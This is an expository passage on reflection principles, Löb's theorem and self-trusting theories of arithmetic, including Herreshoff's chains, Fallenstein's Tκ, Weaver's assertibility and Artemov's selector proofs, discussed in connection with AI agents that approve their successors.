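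Their reply keeps a weaker version of the thesis. They argue that everyone who accepts T is committed to a "semantic core", which includes a notion of truth for T's sentences and the statement that all of T's axioms are true. Any further commitments depend on why the person accepts T. T's rules preserve truth, but to conclude that all its theorems are true, and so that T is consistent, we need induction on the length of proofs, applied to a property that mentions truth. The core doesn't include this induction, and for many theories, including PA in its usual form, it proves nothing new about numbers. A finitist can therefore accept the core, but it doesn't let her infer A from a report that A is provable.

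In *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), Łełyk and Nicolai defend the stronger thesis with two principles. Under invariance, if a simple procedure turns every proof in one theory into a proof in T, then T's commitments include that theory's commitments. Under axiomatic reflection, if elementary reasoning about symbols shows that A(n) is an axiom of T for every n, then T's commitments include "for every n, A(n)". Neither principle alone has to add anything to PA, but together they give uniform reflection.

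1. For any numbers p and n, T proves "if p codes a T-proof of A(n), then A(n)", because checking p is a finite calculation.
2. Let T′ be a theory whose axioms are these statements and some basic arithmetic. A simple procedure turns any proof in T′ into a proof in T.
3. By axiomatic reflection, T′ has the commitment "for every p and n, if p codes a T-proof of A(n), then A(n)". This is uniform reflection for T.
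4. By invariance, T has this commitment too.

The extra strength comes from the steps of the derivation. Step 1 gives a separate reason for each statement, step 2 relabels the statements as axioms, and step 3 generalises over them. The result is close to quantified coherence, but it avoids the contradiction with Gödel's theorem because the general claim is a commitment of T rather than a theorem.

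Łełyk and Nicolai conclude that no theory is epistemically stable, because nobody can believe a theory without a general idea of what its axioms are. They also argue that the semantic core is stronger than it looks. If we present PA as a weak arithmetic plus uniform reflection for that arithmetic, the theorems stay the same, but the claim that all the axioms are true becomes strong enough to prove PA sound. Given invariance, the weak thesis then implies the strong one.

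A finitist can still avoid the derivation's conclusion. Tait admits that she can't describe PRA as a whole, so she may accept each of its proofs individually without believing anything about PRA itself. Łełyk and Nicolai answer that her defenders must then explain how she can hold a position whose axioms she has no access to. That seems less difficult than they suggest, since people speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar, and a program can check proofs in PRA without representing PRA as a theory. So the derivation is persuasive for someone who believes T as a whole, but it leaves open whether every user of T must believe it as a whole.

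### Trust without a justification

Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, agrees with Dean that a person can accept PA and nothing more without being irrational. He defends the weaker thesis that she can come to *know* that PA is consistent without justifying it.

Horsten's account begins with a mathematician who relies on PA but has never asked whether it is consistent. She first notices that she is disposed to accept whatever PA proves. Then she realises that her commitment to PA would collapse if she derived a contradiction in it. She can either revise her commitment or form the belief that PA is consistent. Horsten borrows the idea of entitlement from the philosopher Crispin Wright. According to Wright, we may rely on a presupposition of an inquiry without justifying it if we have no good reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on presuppositions that are no more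 secure. His example is the existence of an external world.

This describes well how most mathematicians seem to regard the consistency of PA. But people whose theories are inconsistent can go through the same reflection. Gottlob Frege could have done so in 1901, a year before he learned from Bertrand Russell that his system of logic contained a contradiction. Horsten can reply that his mathematician gains knowledge only because PA is true and she has good reasons for its axioms. That reply defends the claim about knowledge, but it gives her no way to tell her own case from Frege's. Horsten also limits the account to consistency and doesn't extend it to uniform reflection.

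Brauer (2022) defends a version of the thesis limited to the ordinary soundness schema, which requires a finitist to accept less because it adds only consequences of true Π₁ sentences. The schema still includes the consistency of PRA, which PRA doesn't prove. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* examines what happens when commitments create further commitments. Repeating the two principles of Łełyk and Nicolai yields uniform reflection for every stage below ω², and the paper conjectures that the process reaches at least ω^ω.

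### A new standard each time

Someone who moves from T to T+1 adopts a new standard, at least if her standard is the theory she uses. T+1 proves things that T can't, and it asserts that T is sound. No consistent theory on the ladder asserts its own soundness. The thesis is still about self-endorsement in a looser sense, because she may accept T+1 for the reasons she already had for accepting T. But these reasons don't test T any further. If T is unsound, T+1 is also unsound and wrongly asserts that T is sound.

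If a program can carry out a reasoner's habit of adding trust in stages, it can also list everything the habit would ever lead her to accept. Löb's theorem applies to the resulting theory, even if we treat the habit itself, which stays the same, as her real standard. A machine with such a program could approve successors that stop at some stage it has already passed, but it would still have no proof that a successor with the whole program is safe.

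## Endless chains of successors with the same strength

A line of successors that moves down the ladder of theories must end at the bottom. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore looked for an endless chain of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory trusts the next, meaning that it proves the next theory's soundness schema. A machine that uses T₀ could build a successor that uses T₁, which could build one that uses T₂, and so on forever. No theory in the chain has to trust itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't obviously rule this out.

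### Why the simple chain is inconsistent

In the simplest definition, Tₙ consists of PA and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. This definition is meaningful even though each theory depends on the next without end, because the diagonal lemma can produce one formula that defines all the theories together. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents Will Sawin's proof that a definition of this kind has only one solution, up to logical equivalence.

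Unfortunately, the only chain that fits the definition is one in which every theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including the soundness schema for the next theory. Conversely, PA plus the soundness schema for an inconsistent theory is inconsistent, because the schema leads from "0 = 1 is provable" to 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem also gives a direct argument. Let I be the statement that every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

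1. Suppose PA proves I. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because it trusts Tₙ₊₁.
3. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is what I says.

PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □I → I. By Löb's theorem it proves I, and PA proves only truths.

The second step requires PA to prove the single statement that Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ for every n. Proving it for each n separately would not be enough. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) attributes to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay a result that shows this. There is a computable chain of theories, all extending PA and proving only truths, in which each theory proves the next consistent. But if the theories in a computable chain are consistent, PA cannot prove that each one proves the next consistent.

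### Herreshoff's guard

Herreshoff's repair makes trust conditional on a statement that PA can prove for each number but not for all numbers together. Let ψ(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in set theory". Then Tₙ is PA plus, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

ψ(n) → for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

Assume that set theory is consistent. For any particular n, PA can check that n doesn't code a proof of a contradiction in set theory. So T₅₀₀ proves ψ(500) and trusts T₅₀₁, and the same holds for every other theory in the chain. But PA can't prove the single statement that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that statement is the consistency of set theory, and PA is weaker than set theory.

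The chain is consistent if set theory is. The proof below is adapted from Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* and starts from the assumption that set theory is inconsistent.

1. Work in set theory, and suppose that set theory is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it.
2. Then PA can prove by calculation that ψ(n) is false. The extra axioms of Tₙ have no effect, so Tₙ proves exactly what PA proves.
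3. Tₙ₋₁ is therefore PA plus uniform reflection for PA, Tₙ₋₂ is one stage higher, and T₀ is a finite stage of the familiar ladder. Set theory proves all the finite stages consistent.
4. So set theory proves "if set theory is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent". This is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, set theory is consistent".
5. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. Set theory can verify this by calculation, so by step 4 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, set theory is then inconsistent.

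Each later theory is consistent if the one before it is. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ could prove this by calculation. But Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ would be inconsistent too. Łełyk and Walsh credit the logician Albert Visser with essentially the same technique.

The drawback is that every theory in the chain proves that set theory is inconsistent. To see why, add to each Tₙ the assumption that ψ(n) holds for every n. This assumption satisfies every guard, so the enlarged Tₙ trusts the original Tₙ₊₁. The enlarged Tₙ therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ doesn't refute the assumption, since otherwise the assumption would be false. It thus proves that the enlarged Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA proves that this holds for every n, so by the argument against the simple chain, all the enlarged theories are inconsistent. Each original Tₙ therefore refutes the assumption and proves that some ψ(n)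 is false.

T₀ is therefore much like PA + ¬Con(PA). It proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, but it also proves that ψ(n) is false for some n.

In this construction, T₀ has a two-theory version of quantified coherence, the step from "for every x, A(x) is provable" to "for every x, A(x)". If T₀ proves "for every x, T₁ proves A(x)", then T₀ proves "for every x, A(x)". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed that the construction achieves quantified coherence, which can't be literally true because Weaver's result covers every consistent theory with computable axioms that contains PA, including T₀. Weaver's argument is harmless to the two-theory version, since there it only gives T₀ another proof that T₁ is consistent.

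The claim therefore still holds for closely related theories, but this version lacks some of what made the original property attractive. A reasoner that could prove each instance of a statement was supposed to conclude that the statement holds in general. T₀ instead proves every instance of some statement while also proving that the statement has a counterexample.

### The button that nobody presses

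The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in a 2013 note, shows how a mistake like a false belief about set theory can defeat a simple practical goal. In the version in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it presses the button unless it can prove that a later version of itself will do so.

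Suppose that the agent at step n reasons in Tₙ, from Herreshoff's chain, and has enough time to find the following proof.

1. The next agent will either press the button or find a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will press it.
2. In the second case, a later agent will press it, because whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.
3. Either way, some agent after step n will press the button, so there is no need to press it now.

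The same proof is available at every step, so nobody ever presses the button. Each agent follows its rule correctly and trusts the next agent's theory, but each has proved the false claim that the button will eventually be pressed. No agent ever sees this claim refuted, because the button could always still be pressed later.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory at every time step can't take the second step of the argument, since it would need its own soundness schema. It finds no proof that the button will be pressed later, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle keeps this agent out of the paradox, so a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

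The post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributes the problem to constructing a sequence of logical systems in which each considers the next one sound. That is a fair explanation of what goes wrong in Herreshoff's chain, but a system doesn't have to trust the next one on every kind of statement.

### Goals whose failure would show

Fallenstein's note, which reports joint work with Paul Christiano, removes the false theorems by weakening the trust. In the new chain, Tₙ is PA plus the single axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". Nearly the same proof shows that all these theories are consistent if set theory is. The added axioms are therefore true, so the theories prove only truths. Set theory isn't essential, since ψ(n) could be replaced by the statement that n doesn't code a contradiction in T₀.

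Each theory Tₙ in this chain proves that every Π₁ sentence provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true. A Π₁ sentence states that every number passes some finite check. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false one, some number would fail the check, PA could verify the failure by calculation, and Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. Tₙ rules this out because it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

This is enough for an agent whose goal is not to destroy the world, provided that a finite calculation can determine whether the world still exists at any given time. The goal is then that the world still exists at every time t, and any failure occurs at a particular time. The goal that somebody will press the button is different, because there is never a time when it has definitely failed. Limiting trust to Π₁ statements therefore blocks the second step of the procrastination argument but still lets the agent approve safe successors.

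Fallenstein and Soares extend this approach to agents that maximise rewards. In their model, an untrusted component suggests an action, along with a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as some fallback. The agent checks the proof, and if it finds a mistake it takes the fallback. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the reward at step t has a weight γₜ, with the weights adding up to a finite total. Let uₜ be the expected reward at step t from the suggested action, and vₜ the one from the fallback. The agent must prove that for all S and T,

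(γ₀u₀ + … + γ_S u_S) + (γ_S₊₁ + γ_S₊₂ + …) ≥ γ₀v₀ + … + γ_T v_T.

The left side is what the suggested action earns up to step S plus the most it could earn afterwards. If the suggestion is worse than the fallback, the inequality fails for some S and T. A finite calculation shows this failure if the weights, their total and the expected rewards are computable fractions, so the whole statement is Π₁.

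In the button example, suppose the weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from the moment somebody presses the button. If the agent waits one step, it earns nothing at first and at most 1/2 afterwards. Pressing now earns 3/4 in the first two steps alone, so the agent can't prove that waiting is as good. The drawback is that the agent has to care about when the button is pressed, so a goal such as "find a cure eventually" needs a deadline or a discount to have a suitable form.

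The choice of fallback also matters. A Gödel machine's fallback is to carry on unchanged, and the machine can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine might later accept a faulty proof for any policy, including, by luck, the best one. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove that a rewrite would be strictly better than carrying on. This problem seems less serious for a rewrite that only speeds up the search.

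### How far a chain of true theories can go

A theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π₂ sentence ("for every m there is an n that passes the check"). *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) proves that there is no computable chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. Any theory that proves only truths is 2-consistent, so no computable version of Herreshoff's chain could have every theory both prove only truths and fully trust the next.

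Łełyk and Walsh prove a more general version, and the argument for the original case is short. Suppose such a chain exists. Then every theory from T₁ onwards proves that the next is 2-consistent. This is a true Π₂ sentence, since it says that for every n there is a suitable proof. T₀ is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with this sentence. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent, so T₀ is consistent with the claim that there is such a chain starting at T₁. A weak theory of arithmetic can carry out this argument from the assumption that a chain exists. The theory and the assumption together therefore prove their own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem they are inconsistent, and there is no chain.

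A weaker kind of trust is still possible. A theory is 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π₁ sentence, which means that it never proves a false statement of the form "some number passes this check". Pakhomov and Walsh found a computable chain of 1-consistent theories that each prove the next 1-consistent. This avoids the paradox when "some later agent will press the button" is a statement of that form. If every agent put off the task, T₀ would have proved a false statement of that form, which its 1-consistency rules out. If the agents have limited time to search for proofs, at least one must therefore fail to find its proof, and that agent presses the button.

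It is also unclear in what sense the theories in an endless chain have the same strength. In both Herreshoff's chain and Fallenstein's, Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and it also proves Tₙ₊₁ consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ can't do. So each theory proves strictly less than the one before it, although they all prove everything PA proves. Fallenstein uses a coarser measure, the proof-theoretic ordinal, which for PA is ε₀. These ordinals can't rise along the sound chain and can't fall forever, so from some point on they stay the same. Fallenstein conjectured that they equal PA's from the start.

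### An unknown number of steps

Fallenstein's other proposal, which appears in the 2013 paper, avoids the small losses by letting every agent use the same theory. This theory, Tκ, adds to PA a symbol κ for a number that the theory doesn't specify. For every formula φ(x, κ), it has the axiom

κ > 0 → for every x, if Tκ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1).

If κ is positive, then whatever Tκ proves about κ is true of κ − 1. For example, if Tκ proves that a bridge will stand for κ days, then the bridge will stand for κ − 1 days.

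We can prove by induction that the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition "κ > 0" is false, so the axioms hold trivially. Now suppose they are true when κ is n. Every theorem of Tκ follows from its axioms, so every theorem is also true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1. If Tκ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, n) is true. Since n is κ − 1, the axiom holds.

Löb's theorem doesn't make Tκ inconsistent, because Tκ doesn't prove that κ is positive. Letting φ be 0 = 1 shows that Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent", but Tκ can't prove its own consistency without that condition. Tκ proves no arithmetic statement without κ that PA doesn't already prove, because any model of PA becomes a model of Tκ if we let κ be 0.

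Suppose a machine operates canal gates and may take an action only after proving in Tκ that the action is safe for κ steps, including anything its successors do in that time. It plans to build an exact copy of itself.

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove, since every action is safe for zero steps.
2. If κ is positive, the copy will take an action b only if Tκ proves that b is safe for κ steps. By the axiom, b is then safe for κ − 1 steps.
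3. Building the copy takes one step and does no harm in that step. Adding the κ − 1 safe steps that follow gives κ safe steps.

So the machine can approve its copy, and the copy can approve another in the same way. From the outside, we know that the theorems of Tκ are true for every value of κ, so we can set κ to a million and conclude that the machine is safe for a million steps. Since any harm would happen after some finite number of steps, the machine is safe forever.

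The machine can't reach this conclusion itself, and it is unclear what it believes instead. If κ were 0, its proofs that actions are safe for κ steps would guarantee nothing. It can't rule that out, because if we added "κ > 0" to the axioms of the theory that all the machines use, that theory would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. Adding "κ = 1,000" to the shared axioms also makes the theory inconsistent, because the theory then proves κ = 1,000, and the schema gives κ − 1 = 1,000. We could let the first machine assume κ = 1,000, its successor κ = 999, and so on, but this sequence would again end at 0.

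People who use a letter for an arbitrary number normally generalise at the end of the argument. The machine must reason about κ in the same way but never generalise, because "for every value of κ" includes the positive values. This makes the theory easier to understand as a device for proving facts about machines than as a description of what a sensible reasoner thinks.

The possibility that κ is 0 protects the machine from procrastination. Suppose the machine wants someone to press the button eventually. If κ is positive, it can trust its successor's proof that a later agent will do so, but if κ is 0, the axioms give it no reason to trust that proof. Since the machine can't rule out that κ is 0, the procrastination argument fails and it presses the button. For the same reason, the theory doesn't help with a harmless goal such as "the lock never floods" unless we restate the goal in terms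 of κ.

### The two constructions against the four requirements

The table compares the two constructions from the 2013 paper with what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted.

| Requirement | Herreshoff's chain | Tκ |
|---|---|---|
| An endless line of successors, none weaker than the last | Endless, but each successor proves slightly less | Met for goals stated in κ steps |
| Trust in an external prover as in one's own reasoning | Only if the prover uses a later theory in the chain | Only if κ > 0, with κ − 1 in place of κ |
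| Approval of one's own program | No, since Tₙ doesn't trust Tₙ | Yes, as safe for κ steps |
| Quantified coherence | Only from Tₙ₊₁ to Tₙ | Only if κ > 0, with κ − 1 in place of κ |

Tκ does better, mainly because a machine that uses it can approve an exact copy of itself. A machine in Herreshoff's chain has to move to the next theory even if it only plans to stay switched on until tomorrow. Some of its theory's theorems are also false, while those of Tκ are true for every κ. Fallenstein's sound chain has no false theorems, but its machines also have to move from one theory to the next, and they can trust their successors about fewer things. None of these theories justifies unconditional trust in a colleague's identical calculator, and by Löb's theorem, no consistent theory as strong as PA can.

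### Reflection in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar implemented a version of the κ idea in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015). They used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), in which one can reason about functions and sets as well as numbers. Kumar and others had earlier described HOL inside HOL and proved that whatever this inner copy proves is true in every model of it, meaning every interpretation that makes its axioms true. To conclude from this that "if A is provable, then A", one needs a model in which the inner sentence A means the same as the outer one. Their program, about 1,800 lines of code, builds such a model for a given sentence and proves that the meanings match.

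Building the model requires an assumption that HOL doesn't prove, as Gödel's theorem leads us to expect. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of set theory. Assuming one such cardinal justifies trust in proofs that use only HOL's ordinary axioms. Trusting proofs that themselves assume one requires two in the outer logic, and each further level requires one more.

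Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 report *Vingean Reflection* describes model polymorphism, a technique for getting past the fixed height. For example, an operating system might be forbidden to overwrite a certain file but allowed to replace itself with a new version. L(t) is, roughly, the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The system installs a new version v only with a proof that, for every t, if L(t) holds, then v is safe for t updates.

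1. Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem says that if such a proof exists, then for every t, L(t + 1) implies that v is safe for t updates.
2. The original system is safe for t + 1 updates if every version it may install is safe for t updates. So L(t + 1) implies that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates.
3. A direct check shows that it is safe for zero updates. So for every t, if L(t), then the original system is safe for t updates.

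The system requires this same statement of its replacements, so a new version can keep the replacement mechanism or install a different one that meets the same standard. Each appeal to trust uses up one cardinal and each installation uses up one update, so the two counts stay equal. To conclude that the system is safe for every number of updates, we still have to assume L(t) for every t. If a Mahlo cardinal exists, there is a model in which all these assumptions hold. This is a much stronger assumption than the existence of one inaccessible cardinal.

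Another proof checker, Milawa, already let users replace the whole checker if they first proved that the new one accepts only what the old one could prove. That condition doesn't refer to truth, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it also prevents upgrades from proving anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested an extensible version of HOL that would accept any new checker proved sound.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important difficulty that wasn't obvious from the theory came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets a single statement cover objects of any type. For example, the type that holds the model can't contain a copy of itself, so the reflected sentence must not mention that type.

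The next goal was a toy agent that reasons with model polymorphism. Kumar's team later tried to build one in Botworld, a simple artificial world where they could check every detail. Kumar told Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection was a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and better understood what the proof and a prototype agent would require, but Kumar didn't report finishing either.

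## Weaker theories and weaker claims of self-approval

Löb's theorem implies that no consistent theory containing PA can prove its own soundness schema. Some logicians respond by weakening the theory until it can endorse itself, while others keep PA and require it to prove only a weaker claim about itself.

### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

In 2001 Dan Willard described theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. Their basic operations are subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication. Subtraction stops at 0 and division rounds down, so neither gives a result larger than the number it starts from.

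Addition and multiplication remain as relations between numbers. For example, z is the sum of x and y if z is at least x and z − x = y. For nonzero x and y, z is their product if z/x = y and (z − 1)/x is less than y, where division rounds down. So 12 is the product of 3 and 4, because 12/3 is 4 and 11/3 rounds down to 3. A theory of this kind can prove that 3 × 4 = 12, but it can't prove that every two numbers have a product.

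Products matter because they grow quickly. Starting from 2, doubling thirty times gives a ten-digit number, while squaring thirty times gives one with more than 300 million digits. Gödel's argument requires a theory to prove facts about the codes of formulas, and putting a number into a formula can produce a much larger code. Without products, the theory can't prove in general that such codes exist, so it can't prove the facts about self-referring sentences that lead to Gödel's second theorem.

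We can still construct such sentences from outside the theory, and Willard uses one as an extra axiom: "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one". The theory's proof of its own consistency then consists of citing this axiom. Adding a similar axiom to PA would produce an inconsistent theory, so Willard has to prove, using ordinary arithmetic, that the weak theory stays consistent. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, Willard (2011) calls a system self-justifying only if it is actually consistent, which excludes PA + 0 = 1.

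The definition of proof also matters. An ordinary proof can establish a lemma and use it later through modus ponens. A semantic tableau instead assumes that the conclusion is false and breaks this assumption into simpler parts until every possibility contains a contradiction, with no step for using lemmas. The two methods prove the same sentences, but tableaux can be vastly longer, so a weak theory can't prove that every ordinary proof has a matching tableau.

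Some of Willard's theories prove that every two numbers have a sum, but they can verify their own consistency only for proofs by tableau or similar methods. Others verify it for ordinary proofs, but they can't even prove that every number has a next one. Willard credits Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others with showing that natural theories can't verify their own consistency for ordinary proofs if they prove that every number has a next one.

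Willard's theories lose less mathematics than one might expect. They can include PA's Π₁ theorems as axioms if we reword the theorems to avoid assuming that products exist. For example, "x × y = y × x" becomes "if z is the product of x and y, it is also the product of y and x". The theories still can't prove that every number has a square, or that 2ⁿ exists for every n.

The loss seems more serious when a machine needs grounds for trusting a successor. In Fallenstein's sound chain, each theory can prove that the next one's Π₁ theorems are true, because a calculation would refute any false one. This argument doesn't work in general for Willard's theories, because the calculation may need numbers that they can't prove to exist. They also don't prove their own soundness schema.

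### "Assertible" in place of "true"

Weaver keeps all of PA and adds a predicate, "is assertible", which can apply to sentences that contain it. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a formal proof in any particular theory. Weaver starts with a theory S that extends PA in the language of arithmetic, and adds these axioms:

- "A and B" is assertible exactly when A and B both are.
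- "A or B" is assertible exactly when at least one of them is.
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n.
- If A(n) is assertible for some n, then "for some n, A(n)" is assertible.
- If A and "if A then B" are assertible, then B is assertible.
- If A, then A is assertible. Weaver calls this principle capture.

One further axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible, including those of S.

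Weaver leaves out the converse of capture, "if A is assertible, then A", and finds it suspect because it would imply that every justification is sound, including any that relied on the principle itself. Weaver also uses intuitionistic logic for sentences about assertibility, so the theory doesn't assume that each of them is either true or false. It can still use classical logic for sentences of ordinary arithmetic.

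These two restrictions make the liar sentence harmless. Let L mean "L is not assertible". If L holds, then by capture L is assertible, which contradicts L. So the theory proves "not L", and by capture "not L" is assertible. With the converse of capture, L would hold if it were assertible. Since the theory refutes L, it would prove that L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so the theory would be inconsistent. With classical logic, "not L" would imply that L is assertible, so L and "not L" would both be assertible, and so would 0 = 1. Without either principle, Weaver gets only "if L is assertible, then 0 = 1 is assertible".

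Weaver's theory proves the single statement that everything it proves is assertible. The argument goes through a proof line by line, using the facts that the axioms are assertible and that modus ponens preserves assertibility. PA can't give the same argument for truth because it can't define truth.

Weaver's theory also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It uses the two-case argument that rules out quantified coherence to prove that, for every n, the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. So each of these sentences is assertible, and by the axiom for "every", the general statement is too. Gödel's theorem only prevents the theory from proving the general statement itself.

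It isn't enough for S to be consistent. If S is consistent, we can satisfy all the axioms by calling every sentence assertible, including 0 = 1. If S is PA + ¬Con(PA), Weaver's theory even proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, because the theory proves that 0 = 1 has a proof.

Weaver therefore assumes that S proves only truths. In that case, the new theory proves no false sentence A of arithmetic, nor "A is assertible", "it is assertible that A is assertible", and so on. To prove this, Weaver marks sentences as false in stages, starting with the false sentences of arithmetic and then, at each later stage, marking "A is assertible" for every A already marked. Weaver checks that no axiom is ever marked and that modus ponens never leads from unmarked sentences to a marked one.

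A machine that uses this theory can follow the rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. This rule handles all of Weaver's cases in which a machine acts on its own. For example, if the machine proves "A or A is provable", it can conclude that A is assertible, because either half implies it.

But the machine still can't conclude A. It may open a canal gate after proving that "opening the gate is safe" is assertible, without being able to prove that opening it is safe. Its designer believes that S proves only truths and so has a reason to expect the rule to work, at least where A is a statement of arithmetic, but the machine can't give this reason itself.

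For machines that build other machines, Weaver introduces unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each greater than the next. The first machine may act if it can prove the goal will be assertible κ₁ times over, meaning "it is assertible that it is assertible that ... the goal will be achieved". The second machine follows the same rule with κ₂ in place of κ₁. If the first machine knows that the second will act on such a proof, it can infer that the second machine's result is assertible. This adds one layer of assertibility, which brings the total from κ₂ to the required κ₁, so the first machine may build the second.

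All the machines use the same theory, and the line of machines never ends. But ordinary whole numbers can't decrease by one forever, so the κs can't all be ordinary. Weaver admits that the solution has a nonstandard flavour, and assumes without proof that the two theorems still hold for the enlarged theory.

### Checking one derivation at a time

*The Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2019) leaves PA and its logic unchanged but replaces the single consistency sentence Con(PA) with an infinite list of sentences, "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1" and so on. PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain infinite "numbers" after 0, 1, 2 and the rest. In some of these, an infinite number satisfies the formula for a proof of 0 = 1. Real proofs have finite codes, so Artemov thinks Con(PA) is stronger than consistency requires.

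PA has a selector proof of the whole list. For any derivation D in PA, the selector procedure picks a truth formula that covers every line of D. It then writes out the argument by which PA proves finite sets of its axioms consistent: every line of D is true and 0 = 1 isn't, so 0 = 1 does not occur in D. PA proves that the procedure works for every D, but this doesn't give a PA proof of Con(PA), because the truth formula varies with D.

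*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* argues that mathematicians already accept such proofs. Complete induction is the principle that if a property holds for a number whenever it holds for all smaller ones, then it holds for every number. PA proves this for each property by the same method, and people say that PA proves complete induction, although no single sentence of PA covers every property. A critic can reply that consistency is different because a single sentence of PA expresses it.

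The argument about infinite numbers also proves too much, because if it showed that Con(PA) doesn't express consistency, it would equally show that "for every x and y, x + y = y + x" isn't about ordinary numbers. We normally take PA's variables to range over ordinary numbers, and Con(PA) then means exactly that PA has no proof of 0 = 1.

Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, tries to settle the matter by proving in PA that the list is equivalent to consistency. But the formula used for "every sentence on the list is true" is equivalent to Con(PA) in PA. The list is weaker only if we add its sentences to PA as separate axioms, which adds nothing because PA already proves each one.

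In *Forward*, Chow (2019) considers the general approach tenable but not new. Logicians have long known that they could accept a list of sentences if each has an elementary proof, but Chow thinks most of them hesitate to treat infinitely many proofs as one elementary proof. Artemov can answer that the procedure and PA's verification of it are both finite and that a machine can check them.

But a worthless procedure can pass the same check, such as the one in Weaver's two-case argument. If x doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, the procedure writes out the calculation that shows this. If x does code one, the procedure uses the contradiction to derive that x doesn't. PA proves that this procedure always works.

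The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck used this reasoning to show that a fragment of PA can prove a similar claim about PA + 0 = 1, namely that for every n, the latter theory proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood the proposal, because the original paper had already rejected this notion of consistency. Artemov also requires the procedure to give a genuine argument that D contains no contradiction.

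PA can't check whether an argument is genuine in this sense, so a person has to judge. *Provability of Consistency* points out that logicians also use judgement when they choose Con(PA) over other formulas for consistency. This reply is fair, but it doesn't help a machine that has to decide by itself which selector proofs to accept.

*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* gives a more exact requirement. The procedure must find the axioms that D uses, prove that this finite set is consistent, and conclude that D doesn't prove 0 = 1. Standard set theory can do this for its own proofs, but so can every theory that extends PA with a computable list of axioms. The construction never uses the theory's consistency, so it also works for PA + 0 = 1 and for PA + ¬Con(PA), which also proves that some number codes a contradiction in that same theory. *Serial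 Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* accepts that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the theory.

According to *Properties of Selector Proofs*, PA can give a selector proof of another theory's consistency exactly when it can prove "if PA is consistent, that theory is consistent". This makes selector proofs useful for comparing theories. For PA itself, the condition is the trivial statement "if PA is consistent, PA is consistent", which suggests that PA's selector proof of its own consistency is not much evidence that PA is consistent. The result doesn't show that Artemov's own argument is empty, though, because it covers worthless procedures as well as genuine ones.

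*Provability of Consistency* concludes that nothing in logic prevents AI systems from verifying their own derivations. This seems right but unimportant for a derivation the machine already has, since the machine can check whether the last line is 0 = 1. A machine that builds a successor needs to know about derivations that don't exist yet. It would need quantified coherence to get from "for every D, it is provable that D is harmless" to "every D is harmless".

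### Changing the definition of proof

We can also make a consistency statement provable by changing what counts as a proof. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* gives a crude example, in which a sentence counts as "provable" if it has a proof and isn't 0 = 1. Any theory with a little arithmetic then proves that 0 = 1 isn't "provable".

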